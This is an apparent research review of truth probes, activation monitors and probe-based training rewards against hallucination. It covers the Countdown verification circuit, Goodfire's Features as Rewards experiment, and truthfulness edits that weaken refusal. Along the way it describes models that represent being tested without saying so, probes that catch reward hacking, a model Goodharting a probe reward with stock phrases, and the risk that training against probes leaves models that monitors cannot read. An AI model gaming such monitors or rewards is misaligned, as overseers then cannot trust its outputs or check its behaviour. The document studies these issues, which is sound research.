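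Role-play isn't hallucination, since nobody asked the scholar for modern facts. But the result is a problem for monitors, because a probe that shifts with the persona may pass a false statement whenever the conversation leads the model to adopt that persona. How the model acquires the persona may also matter. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares four ways of inducing one. If one of them changed what a model said without changing the probes' output, a monitor could still detect the falsehood.

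Results were worse for editing, where removing the truth directions undid only 0% to 13% of the persona's effect. If the persona had raised endorsement by 60 points, the edit would reverse at most about 8 points. Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A signal can therefore closely predict a model's answer while having little influence on it.

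A monitor can work even if the truth signal it reads doesn't influence the model's answers, but it is then more fragile, because a change in training or prompting could alter the answers without changing the readings. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Other components may also have compensated for the directions the edit removed.

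### What laboratories monitor for

AI companies read their models' activations mostly to look for misuse and misalignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem because, in the AI Security Institute's results, the only detector that held up well was the one that read the reasoning.

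Anthropic has also used such methods before releasing models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes translating activations into ordinary sentences during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. This revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among those Anthropic examined.

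*AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026* describes work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind on probes that look for misuse and use little enough compute to run on every query in everyday use. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that catch models cheating on their tasks. Goodfire has also used probes as training rewards.

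These sources don't describe checking factual accuracy as a main use of monitors. Companies may run monitors for it without announcing them, but the published hallucination figures come from asking models questions and grading the answers. It probably makes sense to check facts that way, since anyone can compare a date with an outside source, and to use monitors for things like unstated motives, which may show up only in the activations.

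## A traced answer-checking circuit in an arithmetic model

A monitor can read a truth signal even if nobody knows which components compute it. Researchers have traced that computation in most detail in a small model trained on an arithmetic puzzle. The puzzle's prompt contains the number that the answer has to match, so checking an answer is much easier than checking most facts.

### The Countdown task

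In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. A few lines of code can check any answer exactly by confirming that it uses the right numbers and calculating its value.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on this task, rewarding correct answers and a set format. The trained model writes in a fixed pattern, trying one combination after another and following each with a verdict such as "(this works)" or "(not 28)". It therefore always makes its check just before "this" or "not", so the researchers could record its activations there.

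The model seems to check only whether the number it has just written matches the target, without redoing the calculation. In one example, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is a correct solution, but miscalculated the result as 113 and rejected it. The check was right that 113 doesn't match the target, but it didn't catch the arithmetic error.

### From the target number to the verdict

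Lee and colleagues first fitted linear probes to distinguish attempts the model was about to accept from those it was about to reject. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. Adding the probe's direction to the later layers could also change the model's verdict. In the example above, the steered model calculated 87 − 38 + 3 as 52, which was still the wrong answer to the problem, then wrote "Yes, we got it!" The paper gives only a few such examples.

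They then used the probes to find neurons that write the verdict. In this model, the activation that scales a neuron's output vector is

$$m = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the MLP's input, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's input weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that works roughly like a switch. In every layer, Lee and colleagues took the 50 output vectors closest to the probe's "valid" direction and the 50 closest to its "invalid" direction, 0.9% of the total. Many of the valid vectors in later layers promote words such as "correctly" and "yes". The invalid ones promote words such as "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

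The comparison needs information about the target, which attention heads can bring over from the prompt. When the model had just reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number. All but one of these heads are in layer 22 or earlier, while most of the readable valid and invalid vectors are in the second half of the network. This suggests that the heads detect a match and later neurons use that information to mark the answer as valid or invalid.

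To test the connection, Lee and colleagues scored each of the 33 heads by how strongly its output weights would activate the valid neurons. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they kept switching off heads, one at a time, until the model stopped recognising correct answers. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough, and it reduced the activations of most of the top valid neurons to around zero or below.

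The main test used 300 problems that the model had solved and correctly marked as solved. Switching off all 33 heads, or only those three, made the model reject its correct answers and keep searching almost every time. Zeroing the valid vectors was less effective. In one analysis, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" was still the most likely word.

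Zeroing the invalid vectors as well made the model fail more often, even though they should be inactive when an answer is right. This happens because inactive neurons in this model have slightly negative activations instead of zero. A negative activation reverses the neuron's output vector, and the reverse of "incorrect" points roughly towards "correct", so the inactive neurons add a little to the evidence for success.

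This is good evidence that the model relies on these heads, and such evidence is missing for most of the signals in earlier sections. But Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the full circuit. Other ways of scoring the heads gave different sets of up to 17 heads, and turning those off also stopped recognition. Only head 14 in layer 17 appears in every set they list.

The test also covered only correct answers, so it shows what the model needs to accept a right answer, but reducing hallucination requires rejecting wrong ones. None of these edits made the model solve more problems.

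The circuit is also less compact in other models. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, before the Countdown training, switching off the 33 heads still worked, but switching off only the three heads had a partial effect. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, a similar result required switching off 351 of 1,920 heads. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct answer at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it.

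### Checking a fact with no target in the prompt

Lee and colleagues call the Countdown check context-based. Checking a claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be prior-based, because the prompt doesn't contain "Canberra" for an attention head to look back at, so the model has to draw on general knowledge from training. They speculate that the two kinds of check use similar internal states, but they tested only the first. The hallucination most like a wrong Countdown answer is probably a summary that misstates a figure from its source, because the correct figure is in the prompt.

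Even in arithmetic, a model that checks for errors by comparing numbers in the text can miss them. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions. If a solution says that 5 + 8 = 16 but concludes that Jane has 13 apples, certain attention heads detect the mismatch. If it says 16 both times, there is no mismatch to detect. The researchers paired solutions that repeated an error with error-free ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged both solutions correctly in only 12% of these pairs, mostly because it called the incorrect solution valid.

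The models could all do the sums, but the correct result became readable only in later layers, after the middle layers had compared the numbers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 at the next digit, accuracy at detecting repeated errors rose by around 81 points. A similar repair for facts would work only if the model retrieves the right answer at some layer.

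Models can check facts from memory to some extent. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own TriviaQA answers and asked whether each was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its answers were right, it would reject about 93 of every 1,000 answers, 78 of them wrong, and accept another 167 wrong answers. A second attempt raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

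The verdict depends partly on a signal that the model computes at the line break just after the answer, before it is asked to check. Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer, which left the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. So the Countdown check has a prior-based counterpart, but it has been located less precisely and misses most errors.

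Signals learned on one kind of task also transfer poorly to the other. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that a correctness direction learned from trivia questions performs close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Transfer within arithmetic is better but uneven. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums detected errors in GSM8K solutions with up to 85% accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found that arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B share more with one another than with other tasks.

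By contrast, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier on the pattern of connections between active features. Its AUROC was 0.92 on arithmetic expressions but 0.57 on GSM8K. They also corrected one calculation in which the model had multiplied before finishing a sum in brackets. Zeroing a single feature associated with multiplication made the model do the steps in the right order. They describe this as a proof of concept, not a general method.

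The Countdown circuit therefore shows that a model can check its answer and use the result, but engineers couldn't switch the circuit on for factual questions.

### Rewarding a correctness probe

One could train a model to produce answers that score well on a signal instead of editing the signal. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried this on Countdown in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course that uses Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After ordinary reinforcement learning with an exact checker, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning detected correct answers with an AUROC of 0.98 in the smaller model and 0.97 in the larger one.

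The probe was useful when it was used only to read the activations. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised the smaller model's accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the system answered only the half or so of the problems with the highest probe scores, 98% of its answers were right. However, steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy compared with steering along a random direction. Lee and colleagues' steering had changed the model's verdict on an answer, which is probably easier than changing whether the answer is right.

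Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the exact checker with the probe as the training reward, and performance collapsed. The table shows how often the first answer in an attempt was correct. The last column gives the result of ordinary training with the exact checker, measured in the same evaluation.

| Reward in the 0.5B model | First answer correct | Checker alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, before any training with the checker | 7.3% | 55.0% |
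| Probe alone, after training with the checker | 23.6% | 55.0% |
| Checker score multiplied by probe score | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| Checker, on the four of eight attempts with the highest probe scores | 59.8% | 58.3% |

In both collapsed runs, the average probe score rose to about 0.99 because the model had learned to produce text that the probe associated with correct answers. In the first run, every attempt eventually contained at least three of seven stock features, such as "step by step" and numbered lists, compared with 15% of attempts after ordinary training. The correlation between these features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, for example, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. Both runs are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

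Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction began to affect the model's answers after this training. At one steering strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe direction, 17.0% with a random direction, and 23.7% without steering, so most of the gap between the two directions came from the random one lowering accuracy. At double the strength, the probe direction did worse than the random one. With only about 100 test cases, the difference between the directions could easily be due to chance.

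Two designs avoided the collapse. One multiplies the two scores, which works because the checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1 points, so even a perfect probe score can't raise the reward above that. In the other, the probe only selects which attempts to learn from, and the checker still sets their reward. Neither design's gain over ordinary training was statistically significant when the analysis used one attempt per problem. Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe only as a baseline, a reference value that reduces noise in training without changing its goal. This should be safe in theory, but they never ran it.

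They argue that results get worse as training gains more "gradient access" to the probe. This term can't refer to gradients passing through the probe, because the probe's score came from a frozen copy of the model. A simpler explanation is that the collapse occurred only when the probe alone determined the reward. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that a probe-based penalty could suppress cheating and preserve honest performance when the ordinary task reward was kept.

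The collapse might not occur in larger models, since Yeung and Ramaswamy tested it only at 0.5 billion parameters, on one task and with one training algorithm. The successful designs are also hard to apply to hallucination because they need an exact checker, which most factual questions don't have. Training against hallucination may therefore have to rely more on the probe, as in Goodfire's larger experiment with a factuality probe.

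## Using probes to correct and train a model: Goodfire's experiment

In the Countdown experiments, training collapsed when a probe alone set the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as the main reward for a larger model answering open-ended factual questions, and training did not collapse. Their full system cut false claims by 58%, but only about 10 of those points came from the model writing more accurate answers on its own. The rest depended on probes that run while the model writes and prompt it to correct itself.

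### Why factual claims are costly to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score a maths answer almost instantly, but an expert or a model with a search engine has to look up a claim about an actress's childhood home. A long answer contains dozens of such claims, and if the model corrects one, the correction needs checking too.

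The experiment scored 32,768 corrections and retractions at each training step. Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $35 per 1,000 searches, would have cost $344,064 over 300 steps. Scoring them with probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article about the paper, gives a lower figure for the probes, roughly $2,500 for all 360 or so steps.

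These figures leave out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from 76,849 of the model's answers and checked each claim twice with web search, in batches of ten. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Overall, 65.5% of the claims were supported, 22.9% were unsupported and 11.6% were undecided. Gemini also graded about 660,000 of the model's attempts to correct or retract unsupported claims. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, the labels would have cost around $60,000. They can be reused in later runs, but including their cost reduces the saving for a single run from 90-fold to about fivefold.

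### One false claim from start to finish

Prasad and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They took the questions from LongFact++, the collection Obeso and colleagues built for their entity monitor, and added a request for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. They used 20,040 prompts for training and held out 999 for the final test.

In one example, the model writes that the young Grace Kelly put on plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor". The system handles this invented name in five steps:

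1. **Locate the claim.** A small probe reads the residual stream at layer 20 of 48 and predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. It marks "Kylemore Manor" as one claim.
2. **Classify it.** A second probe reads layers 20 and 30 across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If this is at least 0.7, the system flags the claim.
3. **Respond.** In a separate context, the model reads that a grader has flagged the claim. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage to match. Here it writes that there was no such estate, and that Kelly instead trained at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts in New York.
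4. **Grade the response.** A reward probe estimates the probability that the response resolves the error. There is one probe for corrections and another for retractions.
5. **Train on it or insert it.** During training, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. When the finished system is in use, it inserts the response right after the claim, and the model continues writing from there.

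The response about Kelly is only loosely a correction. It denies that the estate existed, but the drama school is a separate fact, not the house's real name.

All four probes use attention, so they are more flexible than linear probes. The classification probe had an AUROC on validation data of 0.94, and the two reward probes each had 0.88.

The reward also depends on more than the probes. An unchanged copy of Gemma reads each response and checks that it is legible, specific and consistent with the chosen action. An illegible response scores −0.2. A vague one scores 0, and so does one that maintains the claim. For the rest, the reward is

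$$R_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \cdot \text{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}} - \lambda)$$

where $p$ is the reward probe's estimate and "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that doesn't fully replace the missing information can earn at most 0.65. The handicap $\lambda$ grows whenever more than 40% of the responses are retractions.

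Without a handicap on retractions, the model would probably retract almost everything, because admitting doubt is easier than supplying the right fact. Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the model properly retracted 50% and fixed fewer than 3% after 60 training steps. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The total was about the same, but many more responses replaced the false claim with a true one.

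### Where the 58% comes from

Before training, Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of roughly 64 claims in total. The paper measures the improvement as

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{H + W - R}{H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the original number of false claims per answer and $H$ the number in the new text. $R$ is the number of those that a response resolves, and $W$ is the number of true claims that the model wrongly corrects or retracts. For the full system this gives $1 - (9.6 + 0.9 - 3.1)/17.5$, or 58%.

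The table splits the reduction into three parts, in percentage points. The full system writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, takes the most common action among them, and inserts the response with the highest probe score for that action.

| | Better answers with no monitor | Fewer errors after inserted responses | Repaired claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, responses inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
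| Trained model, responses kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Full system (best of 32 responses) | 10 | 35 | 12.5 | 58 |

The 10 points in the first column are a side effect, because training scored only the responses to flagged claims, not the answers themselves. False claims in ordinary answers still fell from 17.5 to 15.8. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the model didn't achieve this by saying less.

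The largest part of the drop, 35 points, comes from leaving the responses in the text. After the model has corrected itself once or twice, it makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Goodfire suggests that this stops later claims from building on an early error, and may also make the model more careful in general. Some of the drop may occur because inserted responses use up part of the answer's length limit. Answers with insertions contained 59 claims on average.

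### How much is due to the truth signal

The untrained model with the same monitor achieves 31 of the 58 points, so training on the probes' scores adds about 27. Some of those 31 points may not depend on detecting false claims. The untrained model's responses resolved only 21% of the false claims that the monitor caught, so the accuracy of those responses can't explain most of the benefit. Perhaps any passage that begins "actually, let me check that" makes the model more cautious. Inserting the same kind of passage after randomly chosen claims would test this, but the paper has no such control. It also has no comparison with a plain instruction to be accurate, which would be a natural test because every prompt asks for as many details as possible.

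The reward probes' contribution is similarly uncertain, because Prasad and colleagues don't report a training run that kept the checks for legibility and specificity but removed the probes.

Better evidence comes from a test without further training of the model. The model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the best was selected using either the probes or the model's own written scores from 1 to 10. A single response succeeded 17% of the time. Judging by the published counts, this rose to 34% with the probes and 22% with the written scores. The model's activations therefore seem to contain information about the quality of a response that its written scores don't capture. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded responses and the model had no such training in scoring, so part of the gap may come from those grades.

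### True claims the model stops defending

When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model defended it about 37% of the time. After training, the model almost never did, because it never received a reward for maintaining a claim.

In this test, the full system resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer and withdrew or "corrected" only 0.9 true ones. But 28% of the untrained model's claims were false, and better models make far fewer errors. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the system would spoil more true claims than it resolved false ones once fewer than about 5% to 7% of claims were false. A higher threshold for flagging claims would spoil fewer true ones but miss more false ones, and the monitor already misses 44% of the false claims.

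A wrong retraction can also derail the rest of an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model at one point wrote that it didn't know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Such derailments affected about 3% of answers.

### Why the probes ran on a frozen copy

A model rewarded with a probe may learn to satisfy the probe instead of becoming more accurate. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training generates a response, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes score the copy's activations. Training never changes the copy, so the score can rise only if the text changes.

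That doesn't guarantee the text becomes more accurate. The training runs that collapsed in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment also used a frozen copy. Goodfire's run differed in many ways, including a larger model, the extra checks on each response, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. It isn't clear which of these explains the different result.

There is fairly good evidence that the probes stayed informative. Gemini, not the probes, graded the final responses, and the success rate for a single response rose from 17% to 52% by its grades. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, and using them to choose among 32 responses gave a success rate of about 55% in both cases. The monitor, whose scores were never part of the reward, detected 62% of false claims before training and 61% after.

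Goodfire also argues that the probes' signal remains strong enough after training to help choose among many responses. The published results support this only weakly. Choosing the best of 32 responses raised the untrained model's success rate by about 14 points, but the trained model's by only 3. The paper's curves for up to 256 responses all come from the untrained model. Training may have already captured most of the improvement the probes could provide, but they are now much less useful for telling the model's good responses from its bad ones.

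### Why a model might not use the signal

If the activations already indicate that a claim is false, it is odd that the model writes it anyway. Goodfire offers three possible explanations and expects there are others.

One possible explanation is that the model isn't sure the task calls for facts, since people also ask language models to write fiction. This could explain why inserted corrections help so much, since they make it clear that accuracy matters. But asking for accuracy doesn't always work. Simhi and colleagues found that one model, when told to be "meticulously accurate", gave a wrong answer it had otherwise avoided.

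Post-training may also reward fluent, confident errors because checking facts is too expensive to include. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides related evidence from models that came to give the same verdict every time during reinforcement learning. A frozen probe could still read the truth from their activations, so training can evidently make what a model writes differ from what its activations represent.

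Goodfire's last explanation is that the components that check a fact come earlier in the network than those that produce the claim, and are poorly connected to the output. The early position should help, because later layers can read anything in the residual stream, so the poor connection would have to be the problem. That would fit Galeone and colleagues' finding that the direction for detecting an invented name differs from the one that produces a refusal.

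A simpler possibility is that the signal appears only after the model has written the whole claim, which is when the classification probe reads it. The model then couldn't have used the signal to choose its words, and could at best go back and correct itself. The probe may also have learned from its millions of labelled claims what a typical invention looks like, such as a very specific citation. In that case, the model has the information needed for a warning, but its training didn't teach it to combine that information.

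### The debate about using interpretability in training

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability in training at all. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and save interpretability for detecting misbehavior. If they use the same tools for both, they lose an independent test of the model's behavior.

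Byrnes agrees that this rules out the straightforward version for language models, but thinks other designs deserve study. He gives the example of compassion: people feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to the brain's own beliefs. He argues that this can work if the reward doesn't directly change the part of the system that holds the beliefs, though he later added that rewards could still indirectly undermine the reading of those beliefs. Goodfire's frozen copy meets his condition in one sense, since the reward never changes it, but people would use the trained model, which the reward does change.

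In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) answers critics by arguing that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internal measures to be worse than the rest. He lists several unknowns, such as whether researchers who train a model against a frozen probe could then train a new probe on the finished model. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe during the run, because these could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the independent test that critics want to protect.

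In the comments, one critic objects that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Another commenter points out that the reward models in ordinary post-training are much like probes on a language model's last layer. If so, training with probes is less new than its nickname suggests.

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, responds by suggesting low-compute methods such as SAEs for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing the result. He concedes that the two sets of methods may share assumptions and so fail together. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today.

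The objection is much stronger for deception than for hallucination, because if training made a factuality probe unreliable, ordinary fact-checking would still reveal the model's errors.

### One model, one grader and no replication

The experiment covers a single 12-billion-parameter model, and the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the results, so if it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake and Gemini will grade it as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of its judgments by hand but don't give an error rate. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Silico, a platform for shaping models with interpretability tools. The company has published the evaluated answers, along with randomly chosen examples that include many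 failures.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea, using attention signals as a training reward in systems that retrieve documents. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used SAE latents from a robot's control network as a reward. Actions that scored higher were easy to find, but the robot did not succeed more often.

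*PAIR* (2026) describes a problem closer to Goodfire's design. In tasks with many steps, probes meant to detect correctness can instead track whether a new step agrees with what the model has already accepted. If an early step is wrong, such a probe gives a low score to the step that would correct it, and training on that score discourages the model from fixing its errors. To address this, the paper keeps the probe frozen and adjusts its score using attention patterns. Goodfire's reward probes are also applied to text that follows an error, but they were trained on graded examples of such text, which may be why they could reward corrections.

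## What else changes when truthfulness is edited

An edit aimed at truthfulness can also change behaviour that has little to do with facts. In examples already covered, zeroing one set of attention heads made a model more sycophantic, steering with a latent for familiar names made another invent details about a non-existent player, and steering often spoiled correct answers. The most serious side effect so far is that several edits that raised truthfulness scores also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The damage varies greatly between models, and researchers can only partly predict or prevent it.

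### Weaker refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with malware. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested whether truthfulness edits weaken that training. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two methods, inference-time intervention and TruthX, which uses an autoencoder to learn a "truthful" direction. Both methods made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, but they also made it comply more often with harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and StrongReject.

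Mahmoud and colleagues then learned a single direction from TruthfulQA and steered along it at several strengths.

| Steering strength towards true answers | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Complied with, AdvBench (%) | Complied with, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At strength 2, refusal is nearly intact, but accuracy rises by only 1.2 points. At strength 3, accuracy rises by 5.8 points, but the model complies with 28% to 41% of the harmful requests. None of the strengths tested gives a substantial gain in accuracy with only a small loss of refusal.

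General disruption, rather than a link between truth and refusal, may explain part of this. The steering experiment has no comparison with a random direction of the same size. It also pushed the model towards *false* answers only at strength 1, so it's unclear whether a stronger push in that direction would weaken refusal too. Some of the published replies begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", which suggests the edit was damaging the model more broadly. The edited model is less safe either way, but the cause matters for repairing it.

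Mahmoud and colleagues argue that truthfulness and refusal depend on some of the same attention heads. To find heads linked to hallucination, they switched off one head $h$ at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a wrong answer and a right answer fell:

$$C_h = \left[\log P(\text{wrong}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{wrong})\right] - \left[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{right})\right]$$

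Here $P_{-h}$ is the probability with head $h$ switched off. A positive score means the head favours the wrong answer. A similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies identified the heads that support refusal.

They call the overlap between the two groups "notable" but give no count or percentage, so it can't be compared with chance. Disabling the top 20 shared heads greatly weakened refusal, which is good evidence that refusal depends on them. But they don't report whether disabling these heads also made the model more truthful, as their explanation predicts. Their choice of prompts may also exaggerate the connection, because they ranked the refusal heads using harmful requests that the truthfulness edit had already made the model answer.

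### Protecting refusal during training

The proposed remedy uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the two signals inside the shared heads. Mahmoud and colleagues picked out latents that respond to refusal but not to hallucination. They then fine-tuned the model while blocking any update that would move along those latents. If $g$ is the update that training would normally make, the model receives

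$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi(g)$$

where $\Pi(g)$ is the part of $g$ that lies in the space spanned by the refusal latents.

They tested this on ordinary fine-tuning with common-sense questions, not on either of the truthfulness edits that had caused the problem. In a second test, harmful examples made up about a tenth of the training data.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average accuracy on seven tasks (%) | Complied with, AdvBench (%) | Complied with, StrongReject (%) |
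|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning that protects refusal | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with harmful examples | 75.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Protected, with harmful examples | 73.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The method preserved refusal well and lost less than two points of accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of latents mattered. When the researchers protected random latents instead, the model trained on harmful examples complied with 40% of AdvBench requests and 23% of StrongReject requests. The model trained with the method scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, slightly above the original model's 34.8%. The method can therefore stop ordinary training from eroding refusal, but the training data wasn't meant to improve truthfulness, so it's still unclear whether an engineer could use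 the method to make a model much more truthful without weakening refusal.

### Side effects on other traits

An edit could also disturb traits other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or suppress refusal, and measured the effects on the other behaviours. Their five steering methods differ in how they find a direction (for instance, by subtracting averages or using the main axis of variation) and in whether they add it to the activations or remove it.

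If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ the score after steering, the benchmark defines

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}\right), \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left((y'_d - y_d)^2\right)}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement in the target behaviour that the edit achieved. Entanglement measures how much everything else changed. It squares each change, so improvements count as well as damage.

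Gains on hallucination were weak and inconsistent. The benchmark separates answers that conflict with a supplied text from answers that no source supports. Steering hardly affected the unsupported answers in Gemma and Qwen, while two methods improved Llama's accuracy by about half. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was above 1 for hallucination in only two of the 15 combinations of method and model, compared with 13 for bias.

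The side effects of the hallucination edits were usually small, with some strange exceptions. Edits meant to keep models consistent with a supplied text changed how often they agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning statements. Gemma moved to the left and Llama to the right, and the largest shifts in the study were 28% and 25%. Even an edit that acted only on selected prompts made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests, more openly biased and less accurate on moral questions. However, a different method reduced Llama's hallucinations and also improved some of its social behaviour.

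Social behaviours such as sycophancy and favouritism towards brands were the most vulnerable overall, with losses of up to 76%. Suppressing refusal worsened sycophancy most consistently, so this figure isn't typical of truthfulness edits. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case, so an engineer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that these edits were harmless.

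Siu and colleagues suspect that models store many traits in overlapping directions, so that changing one trait also changes others. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Models that trust any document

A model in a retrieval system is meant to use the facts in the document it is given, even where they differ from what the model has stored. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to strengthen this behaviour in four models. One of their questions is who won the 1994 US college basketball championship. The correct answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but the document was altered to name Duke. A separate distractor document gives an irrelevant fact, that Kentucky won in 1996.

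The table gives results for the simplest method, which adds a difference of averages.

| | Followed the altered document (%) | Correct with no document (%) | Correct with a distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

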